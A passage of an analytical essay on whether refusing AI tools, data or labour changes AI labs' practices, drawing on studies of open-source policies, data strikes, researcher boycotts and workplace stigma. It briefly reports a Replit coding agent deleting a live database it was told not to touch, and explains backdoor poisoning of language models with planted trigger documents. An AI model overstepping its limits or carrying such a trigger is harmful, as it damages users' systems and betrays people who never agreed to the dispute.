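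Reviewing AI-written code can also be discouraging. According to the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), people who review code for the Godot game engine put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching newcomers who may become maintainers. They find it harder to give up their free time when their feedback goes to a machine.

Maintainers can't easily tell which contributions involve AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of them. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting them ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me". The study covers only flagged pull requests, so it can't show how much good AI-written code gets through unnoticed.

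AI-generated contributions are getting harder to detect as the tools improve. Bennée (2026) writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that AI-generated bug reports to QEMU have become more plausible, and that one account filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. QEMU allows AI in bug reports if people disclose it, and its developers have been trying AI for sorting them. de Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal software now involve AI, and says the fixes have gone from mostly wrong to roughly right. As the code improves, maintainers who banned AI because its code was bad have less reason to keep the ban.

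### What GitHub changed

GitHub, a Microsoft company, hosts many open-source projects and sells Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on models from several labs. In May 2025, the developer Andi McClure asked GitHub to let maintainers block issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests made with Copilot. *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2025) reported that McClure's post had gained over 500 upvotes. TechRadar's *Angry GitHub users want to ditch Copilot features "forced" upon them* reported that GitHub still had not resolved the request months later.

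GitHub introduced several controls in 2026, most of which appear in Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026):

| Month | New control for maintainers |
| --- | --- |
| February | Turn off pull requests, or accept them only from approved collaborators |
| June | Limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once |
| June | Let only collaborators open issues, including through Copilot |
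| August | Set pull request limits for all of an organisation's projects at once |

These controls give McClure only part of what the post asked for. They restrict outsiders whether or not they use AI, so a project that wants to accept submissions from human strangers but not from Copilot still has to tell the two apart.

Refusers also probably don't deserve most of the credit for the limits. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* attributes them to volume. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and were merging over 90 million a month by the time GitHub introduced the limits. Two of the three maintainers it quotes praising the limits work on AI agent projects, AutoGPT and OpenClaw. GitHub's *New release* says finer control over pull requests had also been one of the most requested features for some time.

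The bans may have helped GitHub see how serious the problem was. In February, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* called explicit AI rules one of several "rational responses" to the flood. Another was the decision by the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, to stop paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports overwhelmed them. But GitHub would have had good reason to act even if every maintainer had been happy to use AI.

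None of this made Copilot safer. The limits save reviewers time, but they don't change what the model will write, what an agent can do on a programmer's computer, or how a lab tests the model or the agent.

### Pressure from employers

Programmers who work for a company usually have less freedom to refuse. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. That August, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had fired engineers who hadn't tried the company's AI coding tools and had no good excuse.

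A project's ban can protect employees from this pressure. Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, drew attention to kernel developer Lyude Paul's argument that detailed rules may be the only thing that lets some people contribute responsibly "without repercussion from employers". An engineer whose manager wants AI-written patches can point out that the project won't accept them. This works only for code that the employer needs an outside project to accept, which excludes nearly everything a company writes for itself.

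Mandates can also make AI look more popular than it is. Amazon ranked employees by how much AI they used, and some ran agents needlessly to raise their rank, according to vibecodehq, citing the Financial Times. Amazon has since closed the ranking. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said the spending hadn't measurably increased its developers' output. Results like these may lead employers to relax their mandates, but they would do so to save money, not because anyone refused.

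### How many programmers still work without AI?

The software analytics firm DX surveyed 121,000 developers and found that 92.6% used AI coding tools at least monthly, which leaves few holdouts. Experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest that many users would be reluctant to stop.

In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer (plausible range 2% to 39%) when the developers could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. This result supported refusing AI on practical grounds.

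METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. This time METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because more developers declined to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

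Holding back tasks distorts the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 60 with it, so the measured saving falls to 14%.

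The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* exaggerated when it reported that METR couldn't repeat its study because developers refused to take part. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks and thinks only a minority of developers refused. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. A developer who won't give up AI for half of their tasks at $50 an hour might do so for more money or for a cause they believed in.

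METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found that the median respondent would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone earning $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, or 145 times the price of a $20 subscription. METR considers this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model estimated the salaries, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, most of these workers would be very unlikely to give up AI over a lab's safety practices.

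Programmers could still switch labs. The survey asked about AI tools in general, and a programmer who would pay $2,900 to keep a coding agent may barely care whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes it. For most programmers, threatening to move to a competitor is therefore far more credible than threatening to stop using AI.

### Refusing agents or restricting them

A *coding agent* can run commands, edit files and use a programmer's passwords, so it can do more damage than a chatbot that only suggests code. Programmers can avoid this risk by refusing to use agents, or reduce it by setting conditions, such as having a person check every change or keeping the agent away from important systems.

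Some projects allow AI under certain conditions instead of banning it. Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, requires contributors who use AI to test and understand their changes and to answer reviewers themselves. In *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, Red Hat's guide to such policies, Brooks (2026) also favours holding people accountable over banning particular tools.

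Human review has limits because people get tired, and someone who approves 200 harmless commands in a day may not read the next one carefully. Restricting an agent's access doesn't depend on anyone's attention. For example, an agent without the password to a company's customer database can't delete it, even by mistake.

Access also matters for deliberate attacks. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm released malicious code through accounts that projects already trusted. Limits on outsiders would not have stopped those releases. An agent working from a trusted developer's account raises a similar problem, since it may be able to publish whatever the developer can.

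Restrictions could also prevent more accidents than refusal because they reach more people. Suppose 100 companies use coding agents and each has one serious accident a year. If five of them give up agents, there are 95 accidents. If all 100 keep their agents but restrict access in a way that prevents half the accidents, there are 50. Refusal would prevent as many only if half the companies gave up agents, which the evidence from METR suggests is very unlikely.

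Two changes to coding agents in 2025 show where such restrictions have come from. In July, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin complained publicly, and within days Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. Lemkin was an enthusiastic customer, and the public embarrassment probably mattered more to Replit than his subscription.

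The other change came from a lab, Anthropic, which in October added a *sandbox* to its agent Claude Code to confine it to certain files and network connections. The company said that users were tired of approving each command and might stop paying attention, and that the sandbox had cut approval requests by 84% in its own use. This improved safety practice, but the company's stated reason was the experience of its users rather than objections from people who refused to use the agent.

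Two cases are too few to rule out that refusers influenced other changes. But someone who refuses a model because of how it was trained gives the lab no reason to build a sandbox. If a bank refuses to buy a coding agent until it has a sandbox, the lab can win the contract only by making the agent safer.

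## Does withholding data or labour achieve more than withholding money?

AI labs need other people's data and labour as well as their money, so someone who has never paid for an AI tool may still have something a lab wants. Labs train models on text, pictures and code that other people made, and they compete for the fairly small number of researchers who know how to build the models.

### Data strikes

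A data strike can be easier to join than a boycott because strikers can keep using the product. For example, an Amazon customer can keep shopping there but browse privately and stop writing reviews. The main drawback, according to *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), is that strikers usually make the service worse for themselves.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a recommender system, the kind of program that suggests films on Netflix. They took a million film ratings from 6,040 people, trained the system on most of the ratings and hid the rest for testing. For each user who had given at least four stars to ten of the hidden films, the system picked the ten hidden films it predicted that user would like most, and the researchers counted how many picks were right.

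With everyone's data, the recommender system found 77.4% of the films people liked. When a random 30% of users deleted their data but kept using the system, this fell to 76.7%. When 30% stopped using it altogether, it fell to 53.9%. Nearly all of the larger drop occurs because people who leave get no recommendations, which alone would lower the figure to 54.2% (70% of 77.4%). The missing data accounts for only the remaining 0.3 points.

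The fall was only 0.7 points, but the strike still removed half the benefit of personalisation. People liked most of the films they rated, so ranking films by average rating, ignoring personal taste, would have found about 76%. Personalisation added only 1.4 points. A strike by 37.5% of users made the system no better than a method from 1999.

The same simulation on a dataset with 20 million ratings shows how size protects a company:

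| | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of personalisation lost across all users in a 30% strike | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |
| Strike needed to cost non-strikers about a quarter of the benefit | 30% of users | 77% of users |

Data has diminishing returns. Once a system has ratings from thousands of horror fans, another fan's ratings mostly repeat existing ones, so losing a few fans barely reduces its accuracy. Strikes by people with unusual tastes have somewhat more effect. When half the horror fans went on strike, accuracy for the remaining horror fans fell by only 0.24%, but that was about seven times the drop for everyone else.

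By a rough calculation, a Netflix subscriber who withholds data costs the company much less than one who cancels. Quartz put 30% of Netflix's users at about 55 million subscribers, and Netflix has valued its personalised recommendations at about $1 billion a year. If 30% of users withheld their data and lost their personalised recommendations, with no effect on anyone else's, Netflix would lose about $300 million a year, or a little over $5 per striker. Each subscriber who cancelled at $10 a month would cost it $120 a year.

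### Why language models are less exposed

Most of the damage in the larger simulation fell on the strikers, because the system could no longer predict what they liked. By contrast, a chatbot can answer a person's chemistry question without having been trained on that person's writing, so someone who keeps their work out of the training data gets nearly the same service as everyone else.

Language models also train on so much text that a strike would have to be enormous. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a model's error in predicting text is roughly

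*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Their own model had 70 billion such values and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the formula, removing a random tenth of the text would raise its error by about 0.25%, and removing half would raise it by about 2%.

People who withhold data would not be a random sample, and some text is hard to replace. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared small models trained with and without pages whose owners had asked crawlers to stay away. Models trained without those pages had almost the same general knowledge, but they did worse on biomedical questions when the major publishers' text was missing. The gap could widen as more owners opt out. A few medical publishers may therefore have more influence over a lab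 than millions of people who delete their old forum posts.

Labs can respond to a refusal by licensing similar material from someone else or training on *synthetic data*, text that other models have written. Synthetic data isn't a complete substitute, since models can deteriorate if each generation trains mostly on the output of the last. But a lab only needs to replace what the strikers withhold. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even publishers may have little bargaining power if the industry can do without licences.

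Deleting data may also come too late. A lab that has already trained a model on a blog post can keep using the model after the blogger deletes the post. Regulators can sometimes prevent this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Nobody has made the developer of a leading chatbot do anything similar, and retraining a chatbot would cost far more than retraining those models.

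Diminishing returns help people who give their data to a competitor instead, because a small company starts with little data and each contribution improves its product a lot. In simulations described by Vincent and colleagues, data from about 20% of a system's users could give a competitor around 80% of the best performance it could reach with everyone's data. Refusers could therefore help a more careful company by giving it their data, though a small one would still need enough money and chips to compete.

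Data strikes have mostly concerned privacy, pay and consent. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers and other producers of information form organisations to negotiate with AI companies. The terms could address safety by limiting how companies use the resulting models and requiring them to report on those models. For instance, a union of medical publishers could license its journals only to labs that let outsiders test their models. This is still a proposal, and members might prefer to use their bargaining power to get higher fees.

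### Small groups that coordinate their data

A group can have far more effect by coordinating changes to its data than by withholding it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied a small language model that predicted freelancers' skills from their résumés. Members of a group put an unusual dash after every 20 words of their résumés and relabelled those résumés with a skill the group had chosen. The group succeeded if the model learned to predict that skill whenever a résumé contained the dashes.

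Let α be the group's share of the training data, and let ξ be the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal. Let Δ measure how strongly such résumés point to some other skill, from 0 to 1, and let ε measure how far the model falls short of the best possible one. The group's success rate *S* is then at least

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε)

*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the bound in this corrected form. It means that a small group can succeed if its signal is rare enough, because the model has hardly any other evidence about what the signal means.

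Suppose one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the signal, those résumés all point firmly to another skill (Δ = 1), and the model is as good as possible (ε = 0). A group with 0.1% of the data is guaranteed a success rate of about 90%. A group with 0.01% is guaranteed almost no success, because as many ordinary résumés contain the signal as résumés from the group.

In the experiments, groups succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Hardt and colleagues say fewer than a hundred were enough. But people often can't change the label. Groups that changed only their text needed about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, which was between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, and they couldn't reliably make that skill the model's first choice.

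These groups also followed their instructions perfectly. When Karan and colleagues repeated the experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place, success fell in some cases from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members making mistakes could do better than one twice as large with 40% making them, even though the larger group had more members following the instructions correctly. Companies can also weaken such groups unintentionally. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found that a common privacy technique does this by limiting how much any one example can change the model and adding random noise.

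Larger language models are vulnerable too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever their input contained a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed with model size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. This fits the résumé results, since the phrase appeared almost nowhere outside the planted documents.

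Planting a phrase is a poor way to make a lab more careful, though. A hidden trigger is itself a safety flaw that could harm users who had no part in the dispute, and planting one might be illegal. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that image generators learn the wrong things from them, but researchers have since built software that detects and removes the changes. Vincent and colleagues note that if a company finds and deletes the altered data, the group has in effect held an ordinary data strike.

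### Opting out of training

Creators can ask a company to leave their work out of a model's training data instead of trying to sabotage the model. In December 2022, Stability AI agreed to respect such requests when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, the next major version of its image generator. Artists could search for their pictures on a website run by Spawning, a start-up, and mark those they wanted excluded. By March 2023, Spawning had recorded opt-outs for about 80 million works, a few per cent of the dataset behind earlier versions. Most of the requests came through image platforms.

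Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024 but did not publish a list of its training images, so artists couldn't check whether the company had kept its promise to honour their opt-out requests. The requests had no effect on earlier versions, which people had already downloaded and could keep using. An artist who opted out one copy of a picture might not know about copies on other websites.

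Other promises have achieved less. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators say how the company could use their work, but it missed its own deadline of having the tool ready by 2025. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* points out that some companies have instead changed their terms of service to make users agree to training.

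Platforms that depend on artists have conceded more readily. *About the workshop*, from a research workshop on such campaigns (ACA Workshop), lists coordinated "No AI Art" posts on DeviantArt, a site where artists share their work. In November 2022 DeviantArt launched an image generator and told artists to opt out if they didn't want others to train on their pictures. After an outcry, it quickly marked every picture as off limits for training by default. The mark is only a request, which AI companies can ignore.

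Website owners usually opt out with a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers not to copy certain pages. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that in a single year such files closed off 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in one widely used training dataset. Obeying these files is voluntary in most places, but the European Union requires labs to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, which gives a refusal there some legal force. These opt-outs and rules concern consent rather than safety practice.

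### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers are harder to replace than most training data. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the defence company Hanwha Systems. On April 4, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field. The signatories, organised by the Australian professor Toby Walsh, said they would end the boycott if KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

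The president, Sung-Chul Shin, made that promise almost at once, and the researchers called off the boycott on April 9. They had made one clear demand, which Shin could meet by writing a letter. They were also withholding cooperation that KAIST couldn't buy elsewhere, because a university's reputation depends partly on whether leading scientists will work with it.

Whether the boycott changed what KAIST did is less clear. Shin said the university had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open. If that was true, the researchers gained a public commitment that would make it embarrassing for KAIST to start building them later. KAIST is not known to have broken the promise, but outsiders cannot easily inspect military research.

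### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After news of the project spread inside the company, about 4,000 employees signed a letter in spring 2018 asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. A group of engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win other sensitive government contracts.

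On June 1, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles, which ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the necessary certifications.

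The Google employees' protest against Project Maven is probably the clearest case of workers changing how a leading AI company limits the use of its technology. About 5% of the workforce signed the petition, and Google had to compete with other companies for the same engineers. Giving up Maven also cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million at first, and even the $250 million a year that some managers hoped for would have been about 0.2% of the company's 2018 revenue.

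The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the refusal changed what Google did much more than what the military could do. Similarly, a customer who leaves one lab may be replaced by another customer.

Google kept the pledge for more than six and a half years. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance, and its executives argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. By then, military AI had become a much larger market. Google had also become tougher on protest, firing about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

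Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) argue that technology workers acting together can counter a company's drive for growth and profit. The Maven case supports this, but it also suggests that workers have to stay organised to keep what they win. They may find it hard to agree on strategy. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (2025) asked current and former activists to rate different kinds of protest and found considerable disagreement.

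### The 2026 letter

In February 2026, almost 500 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking the leaders of both companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. This was a weaker form of pressure than the engineers' refusal in 2018, because the signatories did not refuse any work.

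The letter did not stop OpenAI from making its deal with the Pentagon. It may have helped persuade OpenAI to amend the contract three days later, though the company was also under other pressure in those days. An unhappy researcher could quickly find a job at a rival, so even a polite letter carries some threat of resignation.

The employees who signed came from two companies, which addressed a problem that had weakened the Maven protest. When only one company's staff object, a competitor can take the contract. To leave the Pentagon without a supplier, enough people at every capable company would have to refuse, and the signatories were far short of that.

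### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI were not developing AI responsibly. According to Huamani (2026), Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at the two labs, most recently working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Coxon's main worry was AI that can improve itself automatically.

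Losing one researcher would not slow Anthropic much, but the announcement drew over 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios. Axios also reported that Coxon left two months before any of the company's shares would have vested. Giving up the shares made the warning more believable, because critics often suspect that people at AI labs exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to raise their companies' value. Coxon no longer had a financial reason to do that.

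Coxon also urged colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) noted that one colleague publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, though this was not a second resignation. Reports from that week describe a great deal of attention but no change in Anthropic's testing or release plans.

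Unlike the KAIST boycott, the resignation was a warning with no stated condition for coming back. Anthropic could not have ended the dispute by writing a letter, as KAIST did, and meeting a demand to stop building more powerful models would have cost it far more than dropping Maven cost Google.

### Who is hardest to replace?

Suppose a researcher who adds $5 million a year to a lab's income resigns, and the lab needs six months to find someone as good. The lab loses $2.5 million, about as much as if 10,000 people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions for a year. The true figure varies a great deal between researchers, but the difference in scale explains why a few dozen of them can get a lab's attention when a few dozen customers can't.

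| Who refused | How easily the company could replace them | What it conceded | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT subscribers, 2026 | Easily, while sales were growing | Tighter surveillance terms, for which others share the credit | No known reversal, but outsiders can't check compliance |
| Artists who opted out, 2022–2023 | Easily, from billions of other images | A promise to leave their work out of one new model | Covered Stable Diffusion 3, but artists couldn't check |
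| Academics who boycotted KAIST, 2018 | With difficulty | A promise not to build certain weapons | No known reversal |
| Google employees, 2018 | Slowly and at some cost | An end to the Maven contract, and a pledge on weapons and surveillance | Pledge removed after more than six and a half years |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Fairly easily, as one person | Nothing reported that week | None |

Withholding labour has achieved more per person than withholding data or money, and its gains were closer to safety practice. The difference may be smaller than it looks in the table, because the KAIST and Maven cases are famous partly because they succeeded. Both led to limits on use, but neither got a company to test a model more thoroughly or delay a release.

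Very few people can refuse in this way, and their influence may not last. A lab that can use AI for more of its research will need fewer researchers, so the self-improving systems that Coxon fears would also make it easier for labs to ignore such refusals.

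## Do refusals change what others find acceptable?

Most people have no scarce skill to withhold from an AI lab, and they spend too little for the lab to notice if they stop. They may still influence the people around them. A teacher who refuses to mark essays with a chatbot, and tells colleagues so, may make them less willing to use one, or at least less willing to admit it.

### How a refusal could spread

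In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule people prefer to follow as long as they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. The teacher's refusal can affect both beliefs. Colleagues see that someone manages without the tool, and they learn that at least one person would think less of them for using it. If a few of them stop using it, the rest have more reason to stop too.

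A refusal can change what other people find acceptable only if they know about it, and often they don't. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), 26% of workers said they had avoided or refused AI at work without telling their manager or team.

### How people judge colleagues who use AI

There is good evidence that people expect disapproval for using AI, and that they are right to. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes them in detail. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

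In the second study, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

In the third experiment, participants acting as managers chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, and earned more money if their choice performed well. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently tended to pick daily users. In the fourth, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. These results suggest that the stigma will weaken as more managers use AI. However, all the participants were judging strangers, and a colleague's long record of hard work might count for more than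 a note about AI.

Later studies measured the penalty. In *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues had engineers review identical code. The engineers rated its author 9% less competent when they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports a spring 2026 experiment in which 961 American office workers judged the same email. Those told that its writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project.

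Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), participants counted emojis in five pictures for a £1 bonus, and some participants had an AI model's answers available. Then 491 other people in Britain each received 40p, which they could spend on destroying those bonuses. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p and earned them nothing.

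| Tasks done with AI | Bonus destroyed when AI use was observed | Bonus destroyed when AI use was self-reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 5 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Punishers paid only about 7p to destroy 36p of a bonus, so this shows real disapproval, but expressing it cost them fairly little. The top row shows a problem for refusers. People who only said they hadn't used AI lost slightly more than people whose non-use was on record, presumably because some participants didn't believe them.

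Counting emojis is also an odd use of a chatbot, and people object to some uses of AI much more than others. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticise using AI for personal messages far more than using it for code or schedules. That limits the financial threat to labs, which earn far more from code than from personal messages.

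### Does disapproval reduce use?

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people use AI less when someone is watching. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that a personnel specialist's assessment would help decide who was invited back at double pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

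Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Those whose switching was visible did so in 26.2%, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1% in the first group. They gave up some chance of better-paid work to avoid looking dependent on AI, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later had returning workers rate one another, accepting three more AI recommendations hurt a worker's rating slightly more than getting an answer wrong.

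This is the best evidence that expected disapproval changes what people do as well as what they say. But most of the AI use continued, and the workers under observation could not hide it. None of these experiments tested whether seeing a colleague refuse AI leads people to use it less, which is the step that matters most to a refuser.

### Hidden use

In most jobs, people can keep using a tool without mentioning it. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI, 69% of those in its general workforce sample mentioned social stigma, according to Winsome Marketing. One of them, a fact-checker, recalled, "A colleague recently said they hate AI and I just said nothing." The fact-checker kept quiet because of the colleague's opinion but went on using AI, and the lab lost no income.

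Survey results differ on how common it is for workers to hide their AI use. Fortune (2025) reported that 48.8% of over 1,000 American workers admitted hiding their AI use to avoid judgment, as did 53.4% of top executives. In a survey of 48,340 people worldwide by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted hiding it and passing off AI-generated work as their own (Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI*). But in Atlassian's 2026 survey of 1,006 American office workers, 94% used AI and nearly 80% were open about it with managers and colleagues. Hiding may have become less common, or the surveys may have differed in their questions and respondents.

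Workers also hide their AI use for reasons other than stigma. Among those who concealed it from employers, 36% liked having a "secret advantage" and 24% cited the public's negative view of AI, according to EMARKETER's *AI at work*.

Hidden use makes refusal look more common than it is. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. Other students, asked to explain the gap, mostly cited shame. KQED notes that students might also overestimate their peers' use. If shame explains at least half of the gap, more than a third of the students who said they didn't use AI were using it, and some of the scientists and artists who said in surveys that they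 abstain may also be using it.

The students' answers also show that people can hold one of the two beliefs in Bicchieri's definition without the other. The students thought nearly everyone used AI, yet they still expected disapproval for using it. A rule does little to restrain people who believe everyone else is breaking it.

### Can a committed minority change a norm?

Refusers are a small minority in most offices, but a small minority can sometimes change what everyone does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, group members were paired at random, and each typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

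The researchers then added people instructed to always use the same new name. In five groups, these people made up less than 25% of the members, and by the end only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, one extra person was enough to change the outcome.

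In this game, a quarter of the group can change the name everyone else uses because people go by their recent experience. Suppose each player remembers the last 12 rounds and uses whichever name was more common in them. If a quarter of the group insists on the new name, a player has about a 1.4% chance of having seen it in most of those rounds. At that rate, someone switches every so often, and each switch makes the next more likely. If only 15% insist on it, the chance is about 0.07%, and switches are so rare that a player who makes one usually switches back before anyone else joins.

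Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure, and there are good reasons not to apply it to AI. In their experiment, one name for a face was as good as another, so a player who switched names lost only the next match, whereas someone who gives up a useful tool loses its benefits every day. Players also couldn't hide the name they typed, while people can often hide whether they use AI.

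To see how much these differences matter, let *b* be what the tool is worth to a worker each week, and let *d* be what disapproval would cost the worker if every colleague disapproved and knew. Let *p* be the share of colleagues who disapprove and *s* the chance that they find out. The worker gives up the tool only if

*p* × *s* × *d* > *b*

In the naming game, *b* is zero and *s* is 1. Suppose instead that a tool saves a worker $100 a week, and that the worker would lose $150 a week if every colleague knew about the use and disapproved. If colleagues always find out, two-thirds of them have to disapprove before the worker stops. If they find out only half the time, even unanimous disapproval isn't enough. Many of the technical workers METR surveyed valued their AI tools at far more than $100 a week.

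The formula also suggests that a norm against AI could last in illustration, where art directors blacklist people they catch using it. There, *d* is very large and most of the artists surveyed already refuse. Medicine may be another such field. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so the stigma won't necessarily fade with generational change. Clinics could respond by buying less AI or by not mentioning it in their advertisements.

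A workplace can just as well develop a norm against refusing AI. Enthusiasts can be a committed minority too, and they often have the chief executive's support. Atlassian found that the laziness penalty nearly disappeared among people whose teams celebrated AI. Molly Sands, who runs the company's research group, said that in the technology industry someone who doesn't use AI is "the one who has to explain yourself". Atlassian sells AI features and didn't assign people to teams at random, so its finding doesn't prove that celebrating AI removes the stigma.

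### Google Glass and its successors

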